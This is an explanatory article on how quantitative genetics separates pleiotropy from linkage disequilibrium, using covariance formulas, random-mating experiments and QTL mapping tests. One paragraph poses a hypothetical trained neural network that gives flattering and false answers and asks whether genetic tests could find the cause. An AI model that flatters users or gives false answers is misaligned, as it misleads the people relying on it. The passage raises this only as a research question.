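# How quantitative genetics distinguishes pleiotropy from linkage disequilibrium, and which of its tests work on neural networks

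## Two causes of a genetic correlation

Quantitative genetics is the study of inherited traits that vary by degree, such as height, milk yield or disease risk, and that usually depend on many genes. Such traits often go together. Heavier finches have deeper bills, for example, and people with a genetic liability to schizophrenia tend to have one to bipolar disorder. A genetic correlation is a correlation between the inherited parts of two traits across the individuals of a population. It can arise because the same genes affect both traits, which is called pleiotropy, or because different genes affect them and tend to occur in the same individuals, which is called linkage disequilibrium. Both causes can operate at once, and the correlation alone does not show how much each contributes.

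Traits can also correlate for reasons other than inheritance. For example, a well-fed child grows both taller and heavier. Walsh's lecture notes, *Selection on Multiple Traits* (2021), describe the usual way to isolate the genetic covariance, which is to compare relatives. The covariance between one trait in parents and the other trait in their offspring equals half the genetic covariance, provided that the two generations do not share surroundings that affect these traits. This method gives the total genetic covariance, whatever its cause.

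### Loci, alleles and linkage

A locus is a place in the genome, and an allele is one of the variants that occur there. Animals and most plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent, and so have two alleles at a locus. An egg or sperm cell (a gamete) carries only one. If swapping one copy of an allele for its alternative changes a trait by a fixed amount, whatever the rest of the genome contains, that amount is the allele's additive effect. Genes also interact with one another, but the formulas below deal only with additive effects because those are what parents reliably pass on.

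Pleiotropy means that one mutation or gene affects two or more traits. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives the example of cystic fibrosis, in which the mutations that cause the lung disease also make men infertile. Pleiotropy is vertical when a mutation's effect on one trait causes its effect on the other, and horizontal when the mutation acts on two otherwise independent traits. Mendel's 1866 paper contains a likely case of pleiotropy. Brown seed coats, violet flowers and a certain pattern of spots appeared together in his peas, and he attributed all three to a single locus. Several very tightly linked loci would have produced the same association, and a few seasons of crosses could hardly have ruled them out.

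Linkage depends on recombination. When an organism makes gametes, its paired chromosomes exchange segments, so a gamete can carry an allele from the organism's mother at one locus and an allele from its father at another. The recombination fraction, c, is the chance that a gamete carries alleles from different parents at two given loci. It ranges from 0, for loci that recombination never separates, to 0.5, for loci on different chromosomes. Two loci are linked if they are close enough on the same chromosome for c to be below 0.5.

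Linkage disequilibrium is a different thing, despite the name. It is a statistical association, in a population, between alleles at different loci. Take an allele A at one locus and an allele B at another, and let P stand for a frequency among gametes. Then

D = P(AB) − P(A)P(B).

If half of all gametes carry A and half carry B, we would expect a quarter to carry both if the two were independent. If 45 per cent carry both, the linkage disequilibrium, D, is the difference, 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.2. *On the Extent of Linkage Disequilibrium in the Genome of Farm Animals* counts "linkage disequilibrium" among the terms that "do not reveal its meaning". Linkage refers to where loci sit, but D depends on which combinations are common at a given time, so neighbouring loci can have a D of zero and loci on different chromosomes can have a large one.

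### The covariance formula

One formula covers both causes, and it follows from counting alleles in gametes. Each locus i has two alleles, and we track one of them. The tracked allele has frequency p(i), additive effect a(i) on the first trait and additive effect b(i) on the second. Either effect may be zero. A gamete scores 1 at locus i if it carries the tracked allele and 0 otherwise. The gamete's contribution to the first trait is the sum over loci of its score times a(i), and its contribution to the second trait is the same sum with b(i) in place of a(i).

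The covariance between these two contributions is a sum over every pairing of a locus i from the first list with a locus j from the second. Each pairing adds a(i)b(j) times the covariance between the two scores. Where i and j are the same locus, that covariance is simply the variance of a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which is p(1 − p). Where they are different loci, it is the frequency of gametes with both alleles minus the product of the separate frequencies, which is D(i,j). An individual unites two gametes. Under random mating these are independent of each other, so their covariances add, and the total doubles:

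Genetic covariance = 2[Σ p(i)(1 − p(i)) a(i)b(i) + Σ D(i,j) a(i)b(j)].

The first sum, over loci, is the contribution of pleiotropy, since a locus adds to it only if it affects both traits. The second, over all ordered pairs of different loci, is the contribution of linkage disequilibrium, and it can be large even if no locus affects both traits. Carey (1988), in *Inference About Genetic Correlations*, isolated the pleiotropic term by assuming that every D is zero. Lande (1984), in *The genetic correlation between characters maintained by selection, linkage and inbreeding*, assumed that each trait had its own loci, so the whole covariance came from linkage disequilibrium.

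Replacing b(j) with a(j) throughout the expression for the covariance gives the genetic variance of the first trait, and replacing a(j) with b(j) gives the variance of the second. The genetic correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances.

### The same correlation from either cause

In two hypothetical populations, every allele has a frequency of 0.5. In the first, one locus raises trait 1 by 1 unit per copy of its allele, another raises trait 2 by 1 unit per copy, and the linkage disequilibrium D between them is 0.2. No gene affects both traits. In the second, D is zero between all loci. One locus raises both traits by 1 unit per copy, and each trait also has a locus that affects only that trait, with an effect of 0.5 units per copy.

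| | Separate loci, D = 0.2 | One shared locus, two private loci |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic covariance | 2 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Genetic variance of each trait | 2 × 0.25 × 1² = 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 × (1² + 0.5²) = 0.625 |
| Genetic correlation | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8 |

A researcher who compared parents with offspring in both places would get 0.8 in each. The variances differ slightly, but nobody knows in advance what they should be.

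Even when pleiotropy is the only cause, the correlation of 0.8 does not mean that the traits share 80% of their genes. In the second population, each trait has two loci, one of them shared, and the correlation is above one half because the shared locus has the larger effect. Carey showed that if all loci have equal effects and equal allele frequencies, the correlation equals the number of shared loci divided by the square root of the product of the two traits' total numbers of loci. Two traits with ten loci each, eight of them shared, would then correlate at 0.8. When effects vary between loci, many different sets of genes can produce the same correlation.

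### Why a zero correlation does not show separate genes

Pleiotropic effects can also cancel. Suppose two loci, again at frequency 0.5 and with D of zero, each affect both traits. The allele at the first locus raises both traits by 1 unit, and the allele at the second raises trait 1 and lowers trait 2 by the same amount. The first locus adds 0.5 to the covariance and the second subtracts 0.5, so the genetic correlation is zero even though the traits share all their genes.

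Carey treated this cancelling of signs as obvious, citing an earlier textbook, and then examined the case where signs agree and only the sizes of the effects differ. In his simulations, 25 loci influenced both traits, and an allele that raised one always raised the other. When the loci ranked in the same order of importance for both traits, the genetic correlation averaged 0.98. When the ranking for one trait was random with respect to the other, and a few loci had much larger effects than the rest, it averaged 0.44 and in some runs fell to 0.10. Two traits can therefore share all their loci and still have a low genetic correlation, even without opposing effects. Pleiotropy alone can produce a correlation of exactly zero only if some effects are opposing.

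Human data suggest that cancelling happens on a large scale. *Bivariate causal mixture model quantifies polygenic overlap between complex traits* (Frei, Holland and colleagues, 2019) introduced a statistical model that estimates how many genetic variants affect each of two traits and how many affect both. The genetic correlation between schizophrenia and educational attainment was only about 0.06, yet the model estimated that they shared 8,300 of 10,800 variants. Schizophrenia and height also had a correlation close to zero, but the model estimated that they shared only about 800 of 10,600.

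The model estimates the number of variants without locating them, so these totals depend on its assumptions about how effects are distributed. Some more direct support comes from 25 stretches of genome that earlier work had associated with both schizophrenia and educational attainment, of which 16 had effects in opposite directions and 9 in the same direction. In *Dissecting the shared genetic architecture of bipolar disorder, major depressive disorder*, Lawrence and Hansen (2026) applied the same kind of model to newer data and found a milder version of the pattern. Bipolar disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder shared over 80 per cent of their variants but had a genetic correlation of only 0.28.

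### Where associations between loci come from

The second term of the formula matters only when D is not zero. Selection, migration, drift and assortative mating create a nonzero D. Physical linkage does not create one by itself, and only slows the loss of an existing association.

Selection creates associations when certain combinations of traits survive better than others. Lande modelled two traits, each controlled by ten loci, with none shared, under weak selection that favoured a correlation of 0.9 between them. With free recombination between the loci for different traits, the genetic correlation settled at 0.028. When each locus for one trait was completely linked to a locus for the other, it settled at 0.627. Selection can therefore sustain a strong correlation between traits that share no loci, but in a randomly mating population it can do this only if the loci are tightly linked.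 In Lande's model, heavy inbreeding has much the same effect as linkage.

Lande thought that a group of tightly linked loci was nearly equivalent to a single pleiotropic locus. Chebib and Guillaume (2021), in *Pleiotropy or linkage?*, tested this by simulating populations of 5,000 individuals over 50,000 generations. Even with no recombination within pairs, linked loci maintained a lower correlation than pleiotropic ones, and the difference grew as mutations became rarer. A single mutation at a pleiotropic locus can shift both traits in a favoured direction, whereas linked loci need a separate mutation for each trait.

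Migration can create linkage disequilibrium by mixing populations with different allele frequencies. Suppose that alleles A and B each have a frequency of 0.9 in one population and 0.1 in another, and are not associated within either. If the two populations are pooled in equal parts, each allele has a frequency of 0.5, so 25 per cent of gametes would carry both if the alleles were independent. In fact 41 per cent do, so D is 0.16, even if the loci are on different chromosomes. Drift, the random change in allele frequencies from one generation to the next, has a similar effect in small populations, where a few parents who carry A and B together may by chance leave many descendants.

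In assortative mating, mates resemble each other more than chance would predict, and a trait in one mate can correlate with a different trait in the other. Pickrell and Coop (2016), in *what is genetic correlation?*, give the example of taller people marrying people of higher socioeconomic status. Their children inherit alleles for height from one parent and alleles associated with status from the other. At first the association is between the two gametes that form a child, which adds a term to the random-mating formula. When the child makes gametes, recombination puts some of those alleles in the same gamete, which produces D.

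Assortative mating across traits can quickly create a genetic correlation. Border, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-trait assortative mating is widespread and inflates genetic correlation estimates*, simulated two traits with uncorrelated genetic effects and a correlation of 0.5 between mates. The genetic correlation was 0.11 after one generation and 0.24 after three, and a standard method of estimating shared genetic effects returned 0.44, although the true value was zero. In data on British and Danish couples, correlations between partners accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in published genetic correlations. Shared genes could explain some of this association, since they would tend to make two traits correlate between partners who match on either one. But the figure was still 68 per cent among pairs of traits with genetic correlations below 0.30.

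How much of a genetic correlation this explains varies widely between pairs of traits. Border and colleagues projected the genetic correlations that five generations of such mating would produce among psychiatric disorders if the disorders shared no genes. The projected correlation was 83 per cent of the published estimate for alcohol use disorder and schizophrenia, and 21 per cent for anxiety disorders and major depression.

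### Why the cause matters

A genetic correlation makes one trait change when selection acts on another. LibreTexts' *The Response of Multiple Traits to Selection* describes a case in the medium ground finches of the Galápagos. Of 634 birds measured in 1976, 15 per cent survived to the following year. Birds that were heavier or had deeper bills survived better. With weight and bill depth held constant, longer bills if anything slightly reduced survival. Yet average bill length rose from 10.63 to 10.95 millimetres in the next generation, because bill length has a genetic correlation of 0.95 with weight and 0.90 with bill depth.

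The finches would have responded the same way over a single generation under either cause. Over many generations, recombination breaks up associations between separate loci, so a correlation caused by linkage disequilibrium fades unless something keeps renewing it, but recombination cannot separate the two effects of a single pleiotropic mutation.

The cause of the correlation also determines whether a breeder can change one trait alone. Suppose a breeder wants to raise trait 1 without changing trait 2. In the first imaginary population, one gamete in twenty carries the allele that raises trait 1 without the allele that raises trait 2. By breeding from individuals that carry this combination, the breeder can give every individual two copies of the first allele. This raises the average of trait 1 by 1 unit, the most its locus allows, and leaves trait 2 unchanged. In the second population,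 trait 1 can rise by at most 1.5 units, and only 0.5 of that comes from its private locus. The other 1 unit comes from the shared locus, which raises trait 2 by the same amount. Selecting against trait 2's private allele could undo only half of that rise.

The same problem arises in medicine. Chebib and Guillaume cite variants associated with a higher risk of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, and a lower risk of rheumatoid arthritis. If a single variant has both effects, a gene therapy that corrects it would lower the risk of one disease and raise the risk of the other. If two neighbouring variants are responsible, a therapy could correct one without changing the other.

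A similar question arises about artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose a trained network tends to give both flattering and false answers, and the versions that flatter more also give more false answers. A single component may produce both behaviours, so that any change to it alters both. Or the network may have acquired a separate component for each, only because flattery and falsehood occurred together in the training examples. Could any of the geneticists' tests distinguish these two explanations?

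## How recombination separates linked genes from shared ones

Recombination can separate alleles at two loci, but it can't separate the effects of a single mutation on two traits. To tell linkage disequilibrium from pleiotropy, geneticists therefore let a population mate at random for several generations, prevent selection, and then measure the genetic correlation again. The part caused by linkage disequilibrium should have shrunk, more slowly the more tightly the loci are linked, while the part caused by pleiotropy should remain.

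### How fast linkage disequilibrium decays

Take a large population that mates at random, with no selection or migration. A gamete in the next generation can carry both A and B in either of two ways. With probability 1 − c, the organism that makes the gamete passes on the two alleles together, just as it received them from its mother or its father. The chance that this combination is AB is P(AB), the frequency of AB among the previous generation's gametes. With probability c, the organism combines an allele from its mother at one locus with an allele from its father at the other. Its parents paired at random, so these alleles are independent, and the chance of getting A and B is P(A)P(B). The new frequency, P′(AB), is therefore

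P′(AB) = (1 − c)P(AB) + cP(A)P(B).

Random mating does not change allele frequencies. Subtracting P(A)P(B) from both sides leaves the new D on the left and (1 − c) times the old D on the right. D thus loses a fraction c of its value in every generation, and after t generations

D(t) = D(0)(1 − c)^t.

The hypothetical population with no shared genes had a D of 0.2 and a genetic correlation of 0.8. Its genetic covariance was 2D and each trait's variance was a constant 0.5, so as D falls, the correlation falls in proportion.

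| Recombination fraction c | Share of D left after nine generations | Genetic correlation after nine generations | Generations for D to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (unlinked) | 0.2% | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 0.31 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.73 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 0.79 | 693 |

In the hypothetical population where one locus affected both traits, the correlation of 0.8 depended only on allele frequencies and effects. Random mating changes neither, so the correlation would still be 0.8 after nine generations.

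Most real traits involve many loci at many distances from one another, so the covariance is a sum of parts that fade at different speeds:

Covariance(t) = C + Σ L(i,j)(1 − c(i,j))^t.

Here C is the pleiotropic part, and L(i,j) is the initial contribution of linkage disequilibrium between loci i and j. The total changes quickly at first, as the contributions of unlinked pairs decay, and then slowly. It levels off near C, plus whatever the most tightly linked pairs still contribute. The correlation follows only roughly the same course, because linkage disequilibrium between loci for the same trait also affects the variances. The first round of random mating also removes any association that assortative mating had created between the two gametes of each individual.

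### Cotton, where the correlation weakened

Cotton plants that yield more lint tend to have weaker fibres, and breeders have used random mating to weaken this correlation. They have to arrange the crosses because cotton largely pollinates itself. A plant from a long line of self-fertilised ancestors has the same allele on both chromosomes at nearly every locus, so recombination has almost nothing to rearrange. Gutiérrez, Bowman and colleagues (2006), in *Development of Random-mated Populations Using Bulked Pollen Methodology*, cite two earlier attempts. Miller and Rawlings reported in 1967 that the correlation between yield and fibre strength had changed from −0.34 to 0.05, and Meredith and Bridge reported in 1971 a change from −0.54 to −0.38 after only two cycles of intermating. Unless selection or sampling error accounts for the changes, at least part of the correlation came from linkage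 disequilibrium.

Two cycles are too few to show how large that part was. A correlation would go from −0.54 to −0.38 if all of it came from pairs of loci with a c of about 0.16, but also if −0.33 came from pleiotropy and the other −0.21 from unlinked loci. After nine generations, the correlation would be about −0.11 without pleiotropy and −0.33 with it. Breeders have less reason to wait that long. Gutiérrez and colleagues thought four generations should be enough for their cotton population, because most of the shortening of the parents' intact chromosome blocks happens in the first four or five.

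Random mating can also strengthen a correlation. *Quantitative trait loci analysis of fiber quality traits* compares 550 inbred lines from a random-mated cotton population with the population's 11 parents. Most correlations between fibre traits were lower in the lines, and a strong one between fineness and stretch disappeared. But fibre strength and fibre length were positively correlated in the lines. Linkage disequilibrium in the parents may have hidden a positive pleiotropic correlation by adding a negative one. Chance is just as plausible, since with only 11 parents a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

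### Wild radish, where it did not

Jeffrey Conner ran a more controlled version of the test on wild radish, a plant that cannot fertilise itself. Conner took plants from a natural population, mated them at random for nine generations, and found no significant change in the genetic correlations between six floral traits (summarised in Weitzman 2002, *Radish correlations and constraints*).

The strongest evidence comes from the lengths of the filaments (the stalks that hold up the pollen-bearing anthers) and the corolla tube (the narrow lower part of the flower), which have a genetic correlation of 0.85. Together they determine how far the anthers stick out of the tube, which affects how much pollen an insect carries away. Sweat bees, the most common visitors in the upper Midwest, remove the most pollen when the anthers sit at an intermediate height. *Rapid Independent Trait Evolution despite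 a Strong Pleiotropic Genetic Correlation* (Conner, Karoly and colleagues, 2011) reports that selection in the field favoured matching lengths in two of the three years measured. Such selection creates linkage disequilibrium, so the correlation could plausibly have come from separate genes.

Conner kept two replicate populations in a greenhouse, each with an effective size of about 600, so drift was weak. He enforced random mating and relaxed selection. If the correlation of 0.85 had come entirely from unlinked loci, nine generations would have reduced it to 0.002, or to 0.33 if the loci had a recombination rate (c) of 0.1. The correlation did not change in either population.

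However, loci with a c of 0.01 would have left a correlation of 0.78, which is hard to tell from 0.85. Conner and colleagues therefore attribute the correlation to "pleiotropy or extremely tight linkage". Weitzman mentions only pleiotropy, but nine generations are too few to rule out extremely tight linkage. The 2011 experiment selected on the same two traits to see how much the correlation slows their separate evolution. The distinction matters little for that purpose, because loci that almost never recombine behave much like a single locus.

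### How much data the test needs

A result of "no significant change" is weak evidence that nothing changed if the experiment had low statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real change. Precise estimates of genetic correlations require large samples. The estimate of 0.85 has a standard error of 0.06, and that precision required 50 fathers, four mothers for each father, and 1,133 offspring.

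Suppose a researcher estimates the correlation before and after nine generations, each time with a standard error of 0.06. The difference between the estimates then has a standard error of about 0.085. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5 per cent level, the true fall has to be about 2.8 times that, or 0.24. A correlation of 0.85 that comes entirely from linkage disequilibrium falls by 0.24 in nine generations only if c is at least 0.036. At a c of 0.01 the same fall takes 33 generations, and at 0.001 it takes more than 300. More plants would help, but the main obstacle for tightly linked loci is the number of generations needed.

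The test's limited power also makes mixed causes hard to detect. If pleiotropy contributed 0.75 to a correlation of 0.85 and unlinked loci contributed the other 0.10, an experiment of this size would usually detect no change. It would probably also fail to detect the complete loss of a weak correlation, such as one of 0.2.

The population has to be large because drift in a small one creates new associations between loci while recombination removes the old ones. Drift also changes allele frequencies, so even a correlation caused by pleiotropy can change. Replicate populations help because drift is unlikely to shift the correlation in the same direction in both.

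Some researchers use the recombination that occurred in past generations. Nagamine, Pong-Wong and colleagues (2009), in *Detection of multiple quantitative trait loci and their pleiotropic effects*, studied a commercial pig population that had been closed to outside animals for at least 15 generations. A region of chromosome 4 seemed to affect two measurements of back fat. If two loci one centimorgan apart (the map distance at which c is about 0.01) were responsible, and their alleles were perfectly associated when the population closed, 15 generations would have reduced the correlation between their effects to 0.86. The estimated correlations were 0.90 for alleles from fathers and 0.94 for alleles from mothers, so either the loci were closer than one centimorgan or there was only one.

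In another pig population, the effects of a region of chromosome 7 on growth before and during a feeding test correlated at only 0.64 and 0.41. Loci two centimorgans apart could still have shown a correlation of 0.72 after 16 generations, so these lower values gave no reason to prefer a single locus over two linked ones.

Nagamine and colleagues call their cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and a centimorgan can hold several genes. Their calculation also assumes constant allele frequencies and large, randomly mating populations, but pig breeders select for growth and leanness, which could have renewed some associations as recombination removed them. Two measurements of back fat are nearly the same trait, so a shared locus is not surprising.

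### Water fleas, with and without sex

Some animals go for long periods without recombination between lineages. The water flea *Daphnia pulicaria* clones itself for weeks or years and then reproduces sexually. A cloning mother passes on her whole genome intact, so selection among clones can build associations even between loci on different chromosomes. The next round of sexual reproduction begins to break up these associations.

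Allen and Lynch (2008), in *Both Costs and Benefits of Sex Correlate With Relative Frequency*, measured the effect of one generation of sexual reproduction on 22 traits. They took about 100 mothers that had just reproduced sexually from each of four Michigan lakes, and hatched an offspring from each mother. They kept both generations as clones in the laboratory and measured them side by side, so a change in surroundings could not explain a difference between parents and offspring.

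The genetic variance of at least some traits changed significantly in all four populations, mostly rising in three and mostly falling in the fourth. The changes were larger where sex was rarer and associations had more time to build up. Linkage disequilibrium affects variances as well as covariances, so a rise after sex suggests that selection had been combining alleles that raise the trait with alleles that lower it, partly cancelling their effects.

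Allen and Lynch found that the average values of traits shifted after sex by between 0.05 and 0.3 standard deviations, depending on the lake. They did not measure correlations between traits. If every allele has a fixed additive effect, recombination alone cannot shift these averages, because it doesn't change the number of copies of each allele. The shift therefore suggests that alleles interact, which the covariance formula does not account for. In species like this one, changes after sex are not due only to the decay of D.

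Dudycha, Snoke-Smith and Alía (2012), in *Correlated responses to clonal selection in populations of Daphnia pulicaria*, picked the ten largest and ten smallest clones from each of four lakes with different histories of sexual reproduction, then looked for differences between the two groups in other traits. They expected these differences to be about the same in every lake if pleiotropy connected the traits to size, but smaller where sexual reproduction was common if chance associations between linked genes were responsible.

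The difference in offspring number between large and small clones was greater in the lakes with frequent sex. In those two lakes, large clones produced about 49 and 52 offspring in their first four clutches, while small clones produced 20 and 26. In the two lakes with rare sex, large clones produced 28 and 40, and small clones 17 and 28. Dudycha and colleagues concluded that selection maintains the correlation, and that frequent sex helps by creating clones with well-matched traits, which then multiply.

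Differences in body size could explain at least part of this more simply. The large and small clones differed in length at maturity by 0.33 and 0.35 millimetres in the lakes with frequent sex, but by only 0.25 and 0.11 millimetres in the others. A bigger difference in size should bring a bigger difference in offspring, whatever causes the correlation. The slope relating size to the other traits did not differ significantly between lakes, except for size at birth, and pleiotropy at the same genes would produce similar slopes. The study cannot settle the matter because it had only two lakes of each type and did not experimentally control how often the animals had sex.

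### Loci that almost never recombine

When c is zero, random mating tells us nothing. This is the case in which Lande considered linked loci nearly equivalent to a pleiotropic one. In the version of that model that Chebib and Guillaume restate, the genetic correlation settles at

ρ / (1 + √(1 − ρ²)),

where ρ is the correlation between the traits that selection favours. A ρ of 0.9 gives 0.63. The mutation rate cancels out of the formula, and so does the size of the mutations.

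Chebib and Guillaume's simulations compared 120 pairs of fully linked loci with 120 pleiotropic loci, and neither really cancelled out. The table gives the average correlations for a ρ of 0.9. "Frequent" means one mutation per thousand copies of a locus in each generation, "rare" means one per hundred thousand, and large mutations had about ten times the effect of small ones. The last column comes from separate simulations of association mapping, which looks for genetic variants statistically associated with a trait. It gives the share of variants that affected only one trait but appeared to affect both.

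| Mutations | Correlation, linked pairs | Correlation, pleiotropic loci | False positives in mapping, linked pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, small | 0.42 | 0.43 | 6.5% |
| Frequent, large | 0.64 | 0.68 | 9.4% |
| Rare, small | 0.03 | 0.08 | 18.5% |
| Rare, large | 0.03 | 0.61 | 7.4% |

The gap between linked pairs and pleiotropic loci was widest with rare, large mutations, the condition Chebib and Guillaume consider the most realistic. A linked pair needs two mutations, and if each has a probability of 1 in 100 million, the chance of getting both together is 1 in 10 quadrillion. Frequent mutation nearly closes the gap because it supplies enough variants at both loci for selection to favor good combinations.

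This makes pleiotropy the better guess when a strong correlation persists through random mating, as it did in wild radish. But the simulations describe what a population can sustain over tens of thousands of generations. If two populations mixed a hundred generations ago, tightly linked loci could still be strongly associated today. Chebib and Guillaume also found that linked loci sustained much stronger correlations when all the pairs sat close together on one chromosome, because a useful mutation could then form a lasting association with any of its neighbours. When mutations were rare, this required distances below about 0.01 centimorgans, or roughly 10,000 DNA bases.

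The mapping results assume a sample of 1,000 individuals and a test of the causal variants themselves, whereas real studies often have to use nearby markers instead. (The paper's text attributes the 18.5 per cent to frequent mutation, but its results table gives it for rare mutation.) Misses were much more common than false positives. Depending on the conditions, the analysis failed to associate 58 to 82 per cent of the truly pleiotropic loci with both traits. A larger sample reduced the misses but increased the false positives, because it gave the analysis more power to detect the association between a variant and its linked partner.

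In simulations, researchers can remove linkage disequilibrium without waiting for recombination. *The evolution of genetic covariance and modularity* describes simulations that shuffled alleles at random among all 1,000 members of each population. This separates alleles at even fully linked loci, so the covariance that remains is due to pleiotropy. In asexual populations that had evolved under correlated changes in their environment, pleiotropy accounted for most of the covariance, and linkage disequilibrium slightly reduced it. A genetic correlation in a population without recombination is therefore not necessarily due to linkage disequilibrium.

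### Inversions and supergenes

Two genes can be far apart on a chromosome and still almost never recombine if they lie within an inversion, a stretch of chromosome that has broken out and rejoined back to front. If an animal has one normal and one inverted copy, and the two exchange segments within the inverted stretch, the resulting chromosomes usually lack some genes or carry others twice. Offspring that inherit these chromosomes rarely survive, so nearly all survivors inherit the stretch whole, in one version or the other. Animals with two inverted copies recombine normally, but this only shuffles alleles among inverted chromosomes. If all the inverted chromosomes carry alleles A and B, and all the normal ones carry the alternatives, the association between A and B persists.

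A group of neighbouring genes that stays together in this way and affects several traits is called a supergene. Chebib and Guillaume count only a handful of known large regions with suppressed recombination. One of their examples is the t-haplotype in mice, a variant of part of chromosome 17 with several inversions. A male with one copy of the t-haplotype passes it on to most of his offspring instead of half. Some of its genes impair his sperm, and another protects the sperm that carry it. Without the inversions, recombination would soon produce chromosomes with the harmful genes but not the protective one.

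Nine generations of random mating would barely weaken this association, so a researcher who relied on them would conclude that one gene caused both effects. Geneticists showed that the genes are separate partly by finding rare mice in which recombination had split the region, separating some of the genes from the others.

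## Mapping crosses, swapping genes and comparing clones

Random mating shows how quickly a correlation fades, but not which genes are responsible for it. Geneticists can also use recombination to map the loci for each trait. Loci for two traits are separate if they map to clearly different places, but if they map to the same place, there could be one gene or several neighbours. To find out which, the researcher has to map more finely or replace the genes one at a time.

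### How a cross locates a gene

A quantitative trait locus (QTL) is a stretch of genome statistically associated with variation in a measured trait. *Mapping quantitative traits and strategies to find quantitative trait genes* (Flint, 2011) describes how to find one by crossing two inbred strains of mice. Mice of the same inbred strain are nearly identical genetically. If two strains live in the same conditions and still differ in, say, their red blood cell counts, the cause must be somewhere in the DNA that differs between them.

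The first generation of the cross, the F1, inherits one full set of chromosomes from each strain. When F1 mice make gametes, recombination joins pieces of the two sets, so each of their offspring, the F2, carries a different mix of the two strains' DNA. The researcher measures red cell count in every F2 mouse and reads its DNA at a few hundred markers, places where the two strains differ, to see which strain each piece came from. At each marker, the researcher compares mice that inherited one strain's DNA with mice that inherited the other's. If their red cell counts differ, a locus that affects the count probably lies nearby.

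The locus may lie between two markers, so geneticists also calculate the evidence at positions there, using the markers on either side to infer what each mouse probably inherited. They usually express the evidence as a LOD score, the base-10 logarithm of a likelihood ratio. A LOD score of 3 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if a locus at that position affects the trait than if none does.

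A scan covers so many positions that some will look important by chance. To set a threshold, geneticists shuffle the trait values among the animals, which destroys any real connection between genes and trait. They then repeat the scan and record its strongest result. After thousands of shuffles, they know how strong a result chance alone tends to produce. In Flint's worked example, which has only six inbred lines, about one shuffle in a hundred gave a result as strong as the real one.

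### Why one cross leaves hundreds of candidates

An F2 reflects only one round of recombination, and a chromosome undergoes about one crossover per generation. An F2 of 200 mice comes from 400 gametes, so only about four of them would have a crossover between two genes a centimorgan apart. Traits vary too much from mouse to mouse for so few animals to show which gene is responsible.

In one scan that Flint presents, the evidence was strongest at 85 centimorgans, but the 95 per cent confidence interval covered about 40 centimorgans. In mice, an interval that long contains roughly 80 million DNA bases and 800 genes. *Fine mapping and replication of QTL in outbred chicken advanced intercross lines* explains that extra markers help only moderately, because most of them lie on the same unbroken pieces of chromosome. Extra animals help, but *Identifying genes for neurobehavioural traits in rodents*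 estimates that an F2 would need more than 10,000 of them to provide enough recombination.

Researchers have also tried to narrow intervals by repeatedly breeding mice back to one strain, until only a small segment from the other remains. Flint reports that this has sometimes led to a single gene, but more often the QTL has turned out to be several linked loci with small effects. QTLs for seizures, obesity, blood pressure and diabetes have all split into several loci this way. If a QTL for one trait is often several genes, two traits that share a QTL may well depend on different genes within it.

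### Testing one locus against two

The simplest way to compare two traits is to map each separately and see whether the confidence intervals overlap. Intervals that don't overlap are good evidence of separate loci, but overlap is only weak evidence of a shared locus, since two 40-centimorgan intervals can overlap even if the loci are 30 centimorgans apart. The correlation between the traits doesn't show whether they share a locus either, so *A statistical framework for QTL hotspot detection* (Wu, Yang and Kao, 2021) groups traits by the estimated positions of their QTLs instead.

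Jiang and Zeng (1995), in *Multiple trait analysis of genetic mapping for quantitative trait loci*, introduced a formal test that analyses both traits together. Boehm, Chesler and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Pleiotropy vs. Separate QTL in Multiparental Populations*, adapted this kind of test to mice descended from eight inbred strains. Suppose that the locus for trait 1 is at position λ1 and the locus for trait 2 is at position λ2. For every possible pair of positions in the region, the researcher calculates the likelihood L, which is the probability of the observed data given the best-fitting effects. The test statistic is

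LOD = log₁₀[max L(λ1, λ2) / max L(λ, λ)].

The numerator is the highest likelihood for any pair of positions, and the denominator is the highest for a single position shared by both traits. The ratio cannot be less than 1, because the pairs in the numerator include those in the denominator. Even if there is only one locus, chance will usually make two different positions fit a little better than one. Boehm and colleagues therefore simulated many data sets with a single shared locus and counted how often the statistic was at least as large as in the real data. In their trials, the test wrongly found separate loci in 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of cases where the traits shared one. It had high power to detect separate loci that were more than one centimorgan apart and had large effects.

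Boehm and colleagues then tried the test on 261 mice. Pain tolerance (measured by how long a mouse takes to react to a hot plate) and anxiety (measured by how much time it spends in the lit part of a box) mapped to the same region of chromosome 8. The best position was near 58 centimorgans for pain and near 55 for anxiety. The LOD was 1.2, meaning the best pair of separate loci made the data about 16 times as probable as the best shared locus did. But 11 per cent of the simulations with one locus gave a value at least as high, so a single locus remained possible.

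This is not evidence of pleiotropy, because the test assumes a shared locus unless the data rule it out, and small samples rarely do. In these mice, the effects of the founding strains' DNA suggested two loci. DNA from two of the eight strains was associated with more time in the light, and DNA from two others with a faster reaction to the hot plate. A single locus with two alleles would have produced similar patterns for both traits.

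The Close Linkage versus Pleiotropism (CLIP) test, which David and colleagues introduced in *CLIP Test*, compares how the apparent effects on two traits change from marker to marker. Most markers have no effect of their own but seem to have one because their alleles tend to occur with those of a nearby causal locus. The apparent effect is the locus's true effect multiplied by the strength of that association. If one locus affects both traits, each marker's association with it is the same for both, so the apparent effects on the two traits are proportional across markers.

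The table shows this for five imaginary markers. The locus for trait 1 is near marker 2.

| Apparent effect on | Marker 1 | Marker 2 | Marker 3 | Marker 4 | Marker 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Trait 2, if it has the same locus | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Trait 2, if its locus is near marker 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

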